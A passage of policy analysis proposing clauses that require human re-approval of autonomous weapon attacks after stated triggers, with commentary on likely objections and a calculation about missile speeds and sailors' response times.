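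1. Before each mission, the commander shall state the triggers that remove the weapon's permission to attack. They shall cover time, area, faults in navigation or target recognition, and people near the target.
2. When a trigger fires, the weapon shall stop every attack that the trigger affects and shall not start another until a person approves.
3. The commander shall name an approver for each trigger. The approver shall see the reason for the halt and current evidence about it.
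4. Silence or a lost link is not approval.
5. An approval covers only the question that the approver answered. It expires at a stated time, or earlier if the evidence for it changes.
6. A commander may approve fire in advance against missiles and other equipment attacking a crewed ship or base, if 1 in 20 trained operators would answer too late. The approval shall name the trigger and expire within 12 hours. It shall never override a friendly identification signal.
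7. The armed force shall record every halt, answer and result.

Paragraph 2 would close the gap in the US directive that arguably lets the munition break off one attack and start another.

Commanders would probably object most to paragraph 4, which lets an enemy protect its tanks by jamming the link after a halt. They might also dislike writing triggers before every mission, though standard lists for common missions would save much of the work. Lawmakers who worry that a statute would be too rigid could put paragraphs 2 to 5 into law and leave the list of triggers to the Pentagon.

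Türkiye and other opponents of a treaty would say, correctly, that the clause goes beyond existing law. They could accept it as national policy without conceding that the law requires it. The ICRC would object that the clause doesn't ban attacks on people. Americans for Responsible Innovation would presumably object that the munition can still destroy a tank without a human decision about that tank, as long as no event triggers re-authorization.

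Paragraph 6 would be the hardest to settle because it covers more than it seems to. On the earlier assumptions about answer times, the slowest 1 in 20 sailors need at least 30 seconds. With the 15 km radar, the commander could therefore approve fire in advance against any missile faster than roughly 370 metres a second, even though a typical sailor has time to answer for missiles at up to 670. Supporters of human control would want the limit set at 670, so that a sailor is asked whenever a typical one could answer in time. About half of the answers would come too late at that speed, so the ship's captain would want 370.
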